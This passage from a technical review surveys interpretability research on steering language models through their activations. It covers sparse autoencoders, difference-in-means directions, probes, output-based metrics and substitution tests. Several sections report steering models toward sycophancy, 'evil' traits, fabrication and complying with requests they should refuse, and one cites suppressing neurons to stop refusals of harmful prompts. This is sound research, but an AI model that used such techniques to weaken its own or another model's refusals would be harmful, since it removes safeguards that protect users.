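| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference-in-means gets a direction from examples by subtracting the average activations on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. This simple method beat sparse autoencoders at both detecting and steering concepts, but its steering score was only about a quarter of prompting's. The probe detected concepts almost perfectly but barely steered the model. Much of the detection task was easy, since a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well as the best detectors.

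Wu and colleagues conclude that steering through activations still works far less well than prompting and fine-tuning, but they see room for progress in ReFT-r1, which learns to detect concepts and steer the model at the same time. They also accept that sparse autoencoders performed poorly partly because of their automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

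Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference-in-means hardly improved. Prompting is harder for steering to beat when the model is better at following instructions.

### What steering costs on exam questions

A steered model may make more mistakes even when its text stays fluent. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured this with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates contrasting examples, finds sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them and sets the strength of each feature.

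The researchers asked two Llama models 171 multiple-choice questions, three from each of 57 academic subjects, while trying to produce 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or misleading. A language model rated the answers for behaviour and coherence, with 5 as the top score.

| Model and measure | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
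| Llama 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B: correct answers | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| Llama 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B: correct answers | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but it made the model much less accurate. When it made the 8B model funny, the model answered only 32% of the questions correctly. Sprejer and colleagues judge that prompting gives the best balance between changing behaviour and keeping answers accurate.

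That verdict slightly overstates the case for prompting. On the 70B model, the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, so the model probably stayed accurate largely because its behaviour barely changed. At a lower strength, Auto Steer might have matched that small change with little loss of accuracy. The experiment can't show whether it would have, because it used only the tool's default strength.

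### Better features and better labels

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these tests used the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which track the text a model is reading, from output features, which promote particular words. Researchers usually choose a feature by the text that activates it, which tends to select input features.

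Arad and colleagues identify output features with a quick test. They list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction favours most, boost the feature strongly on the prompt "In my experience,", and find which of the 20 is now most likely to come next. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is (1 − r/V) × p, minus the same quantity without the boost. One feature that favours "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

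In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and features in the last third had high output scores. Arad and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier analyses of neurons in language models. Features in the middle layers scored low on both.

On AxBench, Arad and colleagues raised the steering score in Gemma-2-9B to 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at the other by keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares these scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for the same layers. But Arad and colleagues' own runs without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. The filter also drops every concept whose feature fails it, so the new averages cover an easier set of concepts than prompting's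 score of 1.07 does.

The other reply concerns labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with ones based on the tags users give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active mainly on posts with that tag, and on most of them. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. In Gemma-2-9B, features from several sites then steered about as well as LoRA had on AxBench. Prompting still worked better, although they state in the paper's subtitle that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

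They used Arad and colleagues' output score to help choose features, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. So labels based only on when a feature was active predicted what the feature did to the text. Descriptions therefore did better here than the earlier failures suggested, though the result covers only the best-matching features for well-known topics.

Choosing features for steering remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, the features whose activity correlates most strongly with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

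### Steering that imitates a prompt

The clearest reversal of the AxBench result comes from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), which studies how prompts work. The study had a model produce a response under a steering prompt, then ran the same response through the model without that prompt. The difference between the two sets of activations is the prompt's intervention at each token. This intervention was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token.

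They replaced the constant strength with one that depends on the activations:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

Training adjusts w, b and v to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces. The version that did this at every layer scored 0.871 on AxBench's layer 20 setting for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting. In Gemma-2-9B it scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting. It gained by including the concept more reliably, but in the smaller model its answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. HyperSteer, an earlier method in which a second network generates the intervention, had also scored slightly higher than prompting, with 0.742 in the 2B model and 1.091 in the 9B model.

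Heyman and Vandeputte got similar results when they steered models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. At the same level of coherence, their steering method expressed these traits slightly more than prompting did in two Llama models, and much more in Qwen2.5-7B (83.9 against 71.6 out of 100). Steering did worse than prompting on formatting instructions. A single direction can't easily represent "use three sections" and "use five sections" as different requests. In Gemma-2-9B, steering satisfied at most 72% of the instructions, prompting satisfied 86%, and using both together satisfied 93%.

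Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, work on the direction instead of the dose. A difference-in-means direction also picks up anything else that distinguishes the two sets of texts, such as topic, style or length, and steering then adds all of it to the model. They compare the target concept with many others and calculate

v = P(μ_t − μ_G),

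where μ_t is the average activation for the target and μ_G is the average over all the concepts. P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along directions where the target's activations are more spread out than those of the other concepts.

To test this, they built a training set in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. Without P, the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With P, the cosine similarity was 0.07 and the score was 0.543.

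In Gemma-2-9B, prompting still scored higher than this method on AxBench (1.03 against 0.84). Steering scored higher on truthfulness (92 against 72), personality traits (82 against 70) and emotions (89 against 77). But the prompts were short, generic instructions, while Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering settings for each concept. On truthfulness, the model scored 79.5 with no prompt, which was better than with the prompt, so a better prompt might have closed some of the gap.

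The steering methods that now match or beat prompting all learn from examples of the desired behaviour, and none of them needs a person to choose a feature by reading its description. Their success shows that steering can work, but it is little evidence that descriptions make models easier to control.

### Forecasting side effects

Steering one feature usually disturbs others. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to forecast how much, using only facts about a feature that are available before anyone steers with it. For a small push along direction v, the change in a later feature j is approximately

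Δu_j ≈ α (g_j · v),

where g_j lists how sensitive that feature is to each of the earlier activations. A direction that overlaps with the sensitivities of many later features should therefore spill over into many of them.

Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured each feature's stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the next-token scores in the same direction across different texts. Collateral is the number of later features that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on those scores. Duan forecast these results from measurements such as how closely other features' directions crowd around a feature's own, which features tend to be active with it, and how widely its direction affects the vocabulary. The forecasts' rank correlations with the real results were 0.40 to 0.59 for one measure of stability and 0.38 to 0.63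 for the number of disturbed features.

Duan then used the forecasts to choose new features that should steer cleanly and others that should not, and steered with both groups on fresh text.

| Model | Stability, clean group vs messy group | Collateral, clean group vs messy group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
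| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 vs 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

The forecasts helped in every model, but they helped on both measures only in GPT-2 small. The most informative measurement also varied by model, from crowding in GPT-2 small to the effect on the vocabulary in Llama. Using this method on a new model would require first steering with a few hundred of its features to learn which measurements matter there. Collateral here means movement in other features, which may not make the text worse.

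Large models sometimes counteract steering on their own. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics. In 3.8% of responses, the model broke off with words like "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time.

### Levers and labels

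Joshi and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a model towards a concept need not be the one the model uses to represent it. Bhalla and colleagues found that the directions from sparse autoencoders were almost perpendicular to those from the logit lens, even when both produced the intended topic. At most one of the two can be the model's own direction for a topic such as yoga, and possibly neither is. When Xenos and colleagues used a skewed training set, their uncorrected direction pointed mostly at the topic of the examples, yet it kept more than half of its score for steering towards the concept.

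Jørgensen and Hansen view steering more favourably. They regard it as "controlled damage" that is of little use in a product but valuable in research, because it can confirm that a label is more than an accident of one dataset. This seems right for the part of a label that describes a feature's outputs. If a feature matched the baseball tag only because those posts contained many numbers, steering with it would be unlikely to produce text about baseball. But steering can't check the part of the label that describes what activates the feature in ordinary use.

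If steering along a direction works less well than prompting, that is also only weak evidence against the description of the direction. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and a prompt can act at every layer and with a different strength on each token. When Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength of single-layer steering vary from token to token, trait expression in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 50 to 75 out of 100 at equal coherence. Training also adjusted the direction, so the varying strength may not explain the whole gain. But the comparison suggests that much of the earlier shortfall came from how researchers applied directions rather than how they described them.

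Better descriptions may not accompany better steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 sparse autoencoders and found a rank correlation of −0.07 between their interpretability and their gains in steering (95% interval −0.20 to 0.07). Jørgensen and Hansen cite the same work for some positive link between interpretability and usefulness for steering, so the answer may depend on the measure of steering.

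Arad and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma-2 that is active on the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strength had no useful effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature's description was correct, even though the feature was useless for getting the model to write about any topic.

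## Why a direction that detects a behaviour may fail to change it

Suppose one layer of a network holds two numbers, *a* and *b*. Both are 1 for inputs of one class and −1 for inputs of the other, and the network's output is *b*. A probe can classify every input correctly from *a* alone, but changing *a* doesn't affect the output, because the output depends only on *b*.

Many other directions detect the class perfectly. The combination 2a − b, for example, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, but adding its direction to the activations raises a by 2 and lowers b by 1, which pushes the output the wrong way. The combination b − a is 0 for both classes, so it cannot distinguish them, but adding its direction raises the output. A probe is trained only on activations and class labels, so training cannot favour the detectors that also change the output. On AxBench, probes detected concepts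 almost perfectly but barely steered the model.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) calls this mismatch a "predict/control discrepancy". Wattenberg and Viégas accept that a probe may pick up only a correlation, as the probe on *a* does, but suggest two other possible causes.

One is that a network may hold several copies of the same concept. Imagine a layer that adds information about the previous word to the activations for each word:

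t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

Here tᵢ stands for the activations for word i, and the matrix A moves the previous word's information into different directions to keep the two words' information separate. If v is the direction for toxic content, the layer's output has two toxicity directions, v for the current word and Av for the previous one. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo" features. A probe trained only on the last word of each prompt, often a harmless word like "the", could easily learn Av. But the toxicity of the next word may depend more on v, in which case subtracting Av would remove what the probe detects and leave most of the effect on the next word. The best intervention would probably subtract both directions, in different amounts that researchers would have to find by experiment.

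The other cause is that people may mistake a feature of the input for a feature of the output. For example, a network may have a feature for "there is an apple", which describes what it has received, and another for "open mouth", which describes what it is about to do. The two often occur together, so a probe trained on labelled inputs may find the direction for "there is an apple" when the researcher wants the one that controls the mouth.

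Wattenberg and Viégas describe their analysis as speculative. They propose looking for a single matrix that maps many features onto their duplicates. Finding one would be strong evidence for echoes.

### Code fences and invented countries

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between directions that detect a behaviour and directions that control it. It did this for two behaviours, mainly in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, and took several of the directions from the model's output weights. Each token has a list of these weights, and adding that list to the final activations makes the token more likely.

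Output format was the easy case. When asked for JSON, a data format that here starts with a curly bracket, the model always wrapped it in code fences, the marks that set off computer code in a chat. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the weights for the fence from the weights for the bracket, which gave a direction that distinguished fenced answers from unfenced ones. Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every answer to a set of simple sums, and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions affected the fences.

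Made-up answers were the hard case. The researchers asked the model 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a probe had an AUC of 1.000, meaning it scored every question about an invented thing above every question about a real one. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

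Galeone and colleagues then tried to change the model's answers by adding directions that detect invented items. A difference-in-means direction, built from the activations on invented and real items, also detected invented items perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often. They built another detector by hand from the output weights, using a direction that favours cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "Paris". Adding this direction cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, and the model refused no questions about real items.

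A refusal direction favours words such as "cannot" over words such as "Yes". Its cosine with the two detectors was 0.12 for the cautious direction and −0.06 for the difference-in-means direction. Unrelated directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. In four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine between the cautious and refusal directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

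That agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because Galeone and colleagues used the same hand-picked words for each model. Both directions give "I" a positive weight and "The" a negative one, but they give "It" opposite signs. If the weight vectors for different words were all perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.11. The near-zero result for the difference-in-means detector is better evidence that detecting and controlling directions can differ, because that detector isn't built from a word list.

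The researchers also turned the cautious direction partly towards the refusal direction. They chose an angle of 15 degrees after a small trial.

| Direction added | Refusals on 20 invented items |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Cautious direction | 85% |
| Cautious direction turned by 15 degrees | 90% |
| Turned by 90 degrees, leaving only refusal | 80% |

Each answer counts for five percentage points here, so the differences between the three directions could be due to chance. The detecting direction did at least as well as the refusal direction, which weakens the claim of "failed control" in the paper's title. Other detectors did fail to control refusal. The difference-in-means direction made the model refuse less often. Amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature by a factor of up to 50 did not change the refusal rate, although the feature was active on 88% of invented items and on no real ones.

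The turned direction also increased refusals on two new sets of 30 questions, from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. But Galeone and colleagues did not try the unturned direction on these sets, so the results don't show that turning it helped.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detecting and controlling directions does not predict which behaviours can be steered. For format, they had used the same direction to detect and to control, which guaranteed a cosine of 1. When they built a format detector from activations instead, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that removed the fences. The cosine was therefore near chance for both format, which was easy to steer, and refusal, which was hard. The two behaviours did differ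 in how well the controlling direction worked as a detector, with an AUC of about 1 for format and about 0.7 for refusal.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the cautious and refusal directions are also nearly perpendicular, yet the model refuses questions about invented things without any steering. This is further evidence that the angle between the directions does not determine behaviour. Some information about what is real must affect the model's refusals in a way that these directions don't capture. The study examined only one difficult behaviour in depth, and the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, resisted the intervention.

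### What limits a push

Sometimes a direction fails to change a behaviour because its probe detects the behaviour poorly. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports on three directions for a model's tendency to give in. Removing the two whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Removing the third, whose probe scored 0.778, reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points.

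Galeone and colleagues' detectors were perfect, so probe quality can't be the whole explanation. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes two perpendicular directions from the same layer. Their probes were equally accurate, but only one direction worked for steering.

A behaviour may also depend on more than one direction. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorted cases of models' written reasoning into three types and steered the models along a probe's direction for how errors spread. Over 11,556 generations, this direction had no more effect than random ones, although one type had too few cases for a firm conclusion. Steering along eight directions together changed 14 of 57 cases of one type. Finding the right place in the network may not be enough either. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the effect of steering at a site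 already known to affect the behaviour grew steadily with steering strength but remained too small.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push into three factors. Let v be the direction of the push and J the matrix of rates at which each token's score changes with the activations, so Jv lists how the push changes every score. Let r be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. Then

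change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv),

where σ is the standard deviation and corr the correlation over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability.

- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), is how much the push changes the output at all. In the opening example, a has none.
- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), is how much room the text leaves for the concept. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of P, it equals √(P(1 − P)). This is 0.5 when P is one half, but only 0.01 when P is one in ten thousand.
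- **Alignment**, corr(r, Jv), is whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others. It is negative for the direction of 2a − b, which lowers the output.

Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them is enough to keep a direction from having its intended effect. Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept.

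Most directions have little capacity to change the model's output. Depending on the model, the output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand, and these changed with the text. Steering is also limited in which tokens it can make more likely. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the likeliest 2.5%.

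Shafran and Geva then trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions. These "causal probes" steered 17% to 118% better than ordinary ones, depending on the model, and were 3% less accurate at detection. Directions that ordinary probes had not used could therefore detect the concept almost as well and control the model's behaviour better.

### Choosing by what comes next

Arad and colleagues had a simpler remedy. They boosted each feature on one neutral prompt and kept only those that made their favoured tokens more likely. To test this, they steered two Gemma-2 models with a random sample of features from every layer and counted how often a feature's 20 favoured tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per continuation for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Keeping an equal number of features at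 random did not change the average.

The filter also helped when Arad and colleagues considered only the late layers, where high output scores are common. However, the test favours the filter because it counts the same tokens that determine the output score. The improvement mainly shows that a feature's effect on one prompt carries over to others.

Some features scored high on both inputs and outputs, but they were less suitable for steering than their output scores suggested. One feature, whose most favoured token was "contact", made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. It promoted what usually follows "contact", just as the feature for "primary" produced "school".

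Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, distinguish features that detect a behaviour in text already written from features that predict that it will occur. They studied four models that reason in writing before they answer. After each sentence of a response, they had the model finish the response ten times and recorded how often the behaviour occurred. Small differences in wording could change the likely outcome substantially. For one prompt, a response that began "Okay, so I need to" had a 70% chance of ending in compliance with the request, compared with 40% for one that began "Alright, so I need to".

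They trained probes to predict these frequencies from the activations at the end of each sentence. The probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already happened, were much worse at predicting it from early reasoning.

Kortukov and colleagues steered with these probes by having the model write several candidates for each next sentence and keeping the one with the best predicted outcome. The table shows how often four behaviours occurred in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

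| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate rewards | 5.1% | 46.2% | 88.9% |
| Seeking wealth | 15.1% | 43.1% | 81.2% |
| Complying with requests it should refuse | 29.0% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| Siding with a user who is in the wrong | 13.8% | 69.7% | 93.9% |

In this model, choosing sentences changed behaviour about as much as adding a difference-in-means direction and damaged the text less. In gpt-oss-20b, adding a direction had a stronger effect on three of six behaviours, but it broke almost every answer for the other three. Adding a direction was also usually stronger in the largest model, QwQ-32B. Choosing sentences is slower because the model has to write each one several times.

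The method never changes an activation, so it can't show that the predictive features control the model from inside. A feature can be useful for selection without affecting the output. In the opening example, someone who kept only inputs with a = 1 would always get an output of 1, although setting a to 1 doesn't change the output.

### Distance measured at the output

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) attribute many steering failures to the assumption that activations should move in a straight line. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages formed a loop, with the days in order. The output probabilities also formed a loop, because the model gave most of its remaining probability to neighbouring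 days.

A straight path between two days cuts across the loop. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday would be 0.22 from the centre, 0.81 from the nearest day and 1.22 from the farthest, so it would not clearly represent any of them. The shorter path around the circle would pass through Wednesday and Thursday. In the model, straight paths made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, while curved paths moved it through the days in order.

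This suggests measuring distances between activations by what they do to the output. The pullback metric does this. Let F be the rest of the network, which turns activations h into output probabilities, and let J be the matrix of its rates of change at h. The metric is

G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h),

where g is a matrix that sets how to measure distance between outputs. The squared length of a small step δh is δhᵀ G δh. Wurgaft and colleagues describe outputs by the square roots of their probabilities, for which g can be the identity matrix. The squared length is then ‖J δh‖², the squared size of the resulting change in the output. Two activations are close if a path between them changes the output very little, however far apart they are in ordinary distance.

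In the opening example the output is just b, so with ordinary distance between outputs, J is (0, 1) and G is

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 |

Under this metric, a step in a, which the perfect detector reads, has length zero, while a step in b keeps its full length. Moon's observability matrix CᵀC has the same form, with plain distance between outputs. Relabelling the activations leaves these lengths unchanged because J changes to compensate, so the metric avoids the objection that internal coordinates are arbitrary. In practice, researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G, which gives every direction some length but makes the lengths depend slightly on the coordinates again.

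Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path through the model's normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, rather than calculating the metric directly. The resulting paths followed the curve of the activations more closely than straight lines did. For weekdays, the fit (R²) was 0.77 for these paths and 0.42 for straight lines. For questions about people's ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24.

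Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, calculated the metric exactly for weekdays and trained a small network to approximate it with less computation. The approximation produced almost identical paths. Training used differences between outputs and did not require labelled activations or the order of the days.

The table shows how much outputs differed from the model's normal ones along each kind of path. Lower is better, but the two studies use different scales, so figures can only be compared within each study.

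| Task | Wurgaft: straight | Wurgaft: curved | Oozeer: straight | Oozeer: curved | Oozeer: learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

Curved paths worked much better than straight ones in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, but about equally well in Oozeer and colleagues'. In the later study, both kinds of path often failed to produce the intended answer. In the weekday task, the intended answer was the model's top choice at the end of only 29% of these paths, compared with 76% for the learned metric. A path that barely changes the output can stay close to normal behaviour without steering the model towards the intended answer. The learned metric had an advantage, however, because its paths replaced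 all 4,096 activations at the chosen layer, while the other methods changed only a 64-dimensional part.

Both studies used tasks in which the answer is the concept itself and the concepts have a simple order. Straight and curved paths begin and end at the same activations, so the choice of path affects only the activations in between. Neither study showed that a curved path would help with refusal or made-up answers, where the first problem is to find what controls the behaviour.

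### Where the descriptions go wrong

"Active on invented names" accurately describes Galeone and colleagues' detectors, regardless of what happens when they are added to the activations. But this does not show that the model uses those directions to decide whether to refuse. Galeone and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the cautious direction's component near the end of the network. The probability that the model would begin its answer about Norlandia with "Nor", copying the name from the question, was almost unchanged.

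Sometimes a direction or neuron that detects something in the input also controls the related behaviour. Galeone and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arditi and others, in which a direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts also controlled refusal. They also cite a 2026 study by Kazemi and others, which found single neurons that detected harmful prompts, and suppressing them stopped models from refusing those prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen's labels, based only on when features were active, predicted steering effects for their best-matching features. A description based on inputs is therefore a reasonable source of guesses about outputs, as long as someone tests them.

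Describing a direction by its outputs solves only part of the problem. Shafran and Geva found that the same direction could promote a concept in one text and suppress it in another. So the label "promotes refusal" can be wrong on some prompts, just as "detects invented names" can be wrong about what the model does next. The gap between what a direction detects and what it does is mainly a reason not to infer effects from inputs. But because the effects depend on context, short output labels that leave out when an effect occurs are also less reliable.

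## Substitution tests: putting the symbolic account in the network's place

A substitution test can reveal whether a description leaves out something important. A researcher replaces part of the network's computation with the values it should produce according to the description, then checks whether the network's outputs stay the same. This is harder to pass than a prediction test because the description has to supply everything the rest of the network uses, which "either input is on" failed to do in the exclusive-or network. It is also harder to pass than a steering test, where a direction only has to change the output in the intended way.

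### Hand-written neurons and swapped activations

*Curve Circuits* (2021) describes an early attempt with InceptionV1, a photograph classifier. The researchers worked out from the weights how its neurons detect curves, then wrote new weights by hand that used the same ideas. The hand-written neurons responded much as the originals did to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations. To complete the substitution test, one puts the hand-written neurons into the network and compares its classifications before and after, since the two sets might agree on clean synthetic curves but differ on photographs.

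Causal scrubbing avoids writing new weights by borrowing activations from the network itself. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, present it as a way to score hypotheses about what information each part of a model carries. It has four steps:

1. State what each part of the network is supposed to compute.
2. For a given input, find other inputs on which a part would compute the same thing if the hypothesis were right.
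3. Replace that part's activation with its activation on one of those inputs, chosen at random.
4. Check whether the network still behaves as before.

Suppose a network classifies strings by whether their brackets are correctly nested, and the hypothesis is that one unit tracks only whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Copying that unit's activation from "(())" to "()()()" should then leave the network's answer unchanged. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* reports tests of this kind on a bracket-matching network and on the mechanism that lets a small language model continue repeated sequences. Because the activation is copied from another input, the researcher doesn't have to choose a number to stand for "true". In the exclusive-or network, copying h1 from (1,1) to (0,1) changes the output from 1 to 2, which shows that h1 carries more than "either input is on".

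Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the output alone. An interchange intervention makes swaps that should change it, and a symbolic program predicts how:

1. Write a program that does the task and has named intermediate values.
2. Say which part of the network holds each value.
3. Run the program and the network on two inputs.
4. In the program, copy one intermediate value from the second run into the first. In the network, copy the activations that are supposed to hold that value.
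5. Check whether the network's new output matches the program's.

For example, a program might take four items, check whether the two items in each pair are equal, and return "true" if both checks give the same result. On A, A, B, B both pairs are equal, so the program returns "true". If the left pair's value is replaced with its value from A, B, C, C, which is "unequal", the program returns "false". The network's answer should also become "false" after the corresponding swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the program and the network agree. Ordinary patching shows that a part affects the answer, but this test also requires predicting the new answer.

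Researchers used an early version of the method in 2020 to study how language models judge whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences contain negation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that someone has to choose which matches between program and network to test, and could miss the real structure by choosing the wrong ones. The method is based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which a program is an abstraction of a network if changes to the program's values always have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends the theory as a safeguard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

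### Fillers and roles

These tests usually replace a few activations at a time. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced a network's whole encoding of its input with the output of an equation. Their simplest case is a network that reverses lists of up to six letters. Its encoder turns a list such as Q, M, Z into a fixed set of activations, and its decoder uses only those activations to write Z, M, Q. The activations must therefore contain both the letters and their order.

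If each letter had its own vector and the encoder simply added them up, Q, M and M, Q would get the same encoding. McCoy and colleagues get round this with a formalism from cognitive science, the tensor product representation. Each element of a structure is a filler, and its position is a role. In this case the letter Q is a filler and "first" is a role. The encoding of a whole list is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

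where fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid.

Suppose Q is (1, 2), M is (3, 1), "first" is (1, 0) and "second" is (0, 1). The grids then look like this:

| | Q as first | M as second | The list Q, M | The list M, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
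| Top row | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Bottom row | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

The two lists now have different grids, and anyone who knows the role vectors can recover the letters. In the grid for Q, M, the first column is (1, 2), which is the vector for Q. The matrix W and the constant b then turn the grid into a vector of the same length as the network's activations. W can stretch and rotate the grid, so no single neuron has to stand for a letter or a position.

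The test has four steps:

1. Record the encoder's activations for many lists.
2. Choose a set of roles, and train the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b until the equation's output is as close as possible to those activations.
3. On new lists, discard the encoder's activations and give the decoder the equation's output.
4. Count how often the decoder still writes the entire reversed list correctly.

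McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the network, all of which reversed every test list correctly. Of the several kinds of role they then compared, the best was a two-ended position, which records how many letters come before and after each letter. In Q, M, Z, C, for instance, M has one letter before it and two after. With these roles, the worst result across the ten copies was 99.98%. Positions counted from the end did nearly as well, as one might expect for reversal. Positions counted from the start did poorly, as did giving every letter the same role, which records the letters but not their order.

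These failures show that the equation cannot fit just anything. With positions counted from the start, for example, it must satisfy

E(Q, M, Z) − E(Q, S) + E(V, S) = E(V, M, Z),

because the contributions of Q and S cancel. A network need not obey such a rule. Nor did the number of roles decide which scheme won. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours did worse than two-ended positions, although there were 729 of them and only 21 two-ended positions.

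Two-ended positions also worked for copying lists and for taking letters alternately from the two ends, in four types of network. Average accuracy was at least 97.3% for every combination of task and network. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the input order doesn't matter, the equation worked well without positions.

### Replacing a language model's activations

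A language model has no single vector that must contain its whole input. McCoy and colleagues therefore took the activations of seven language models at the full stop after a list or sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from these activations, then gave that network the equation's output in place of the activations.

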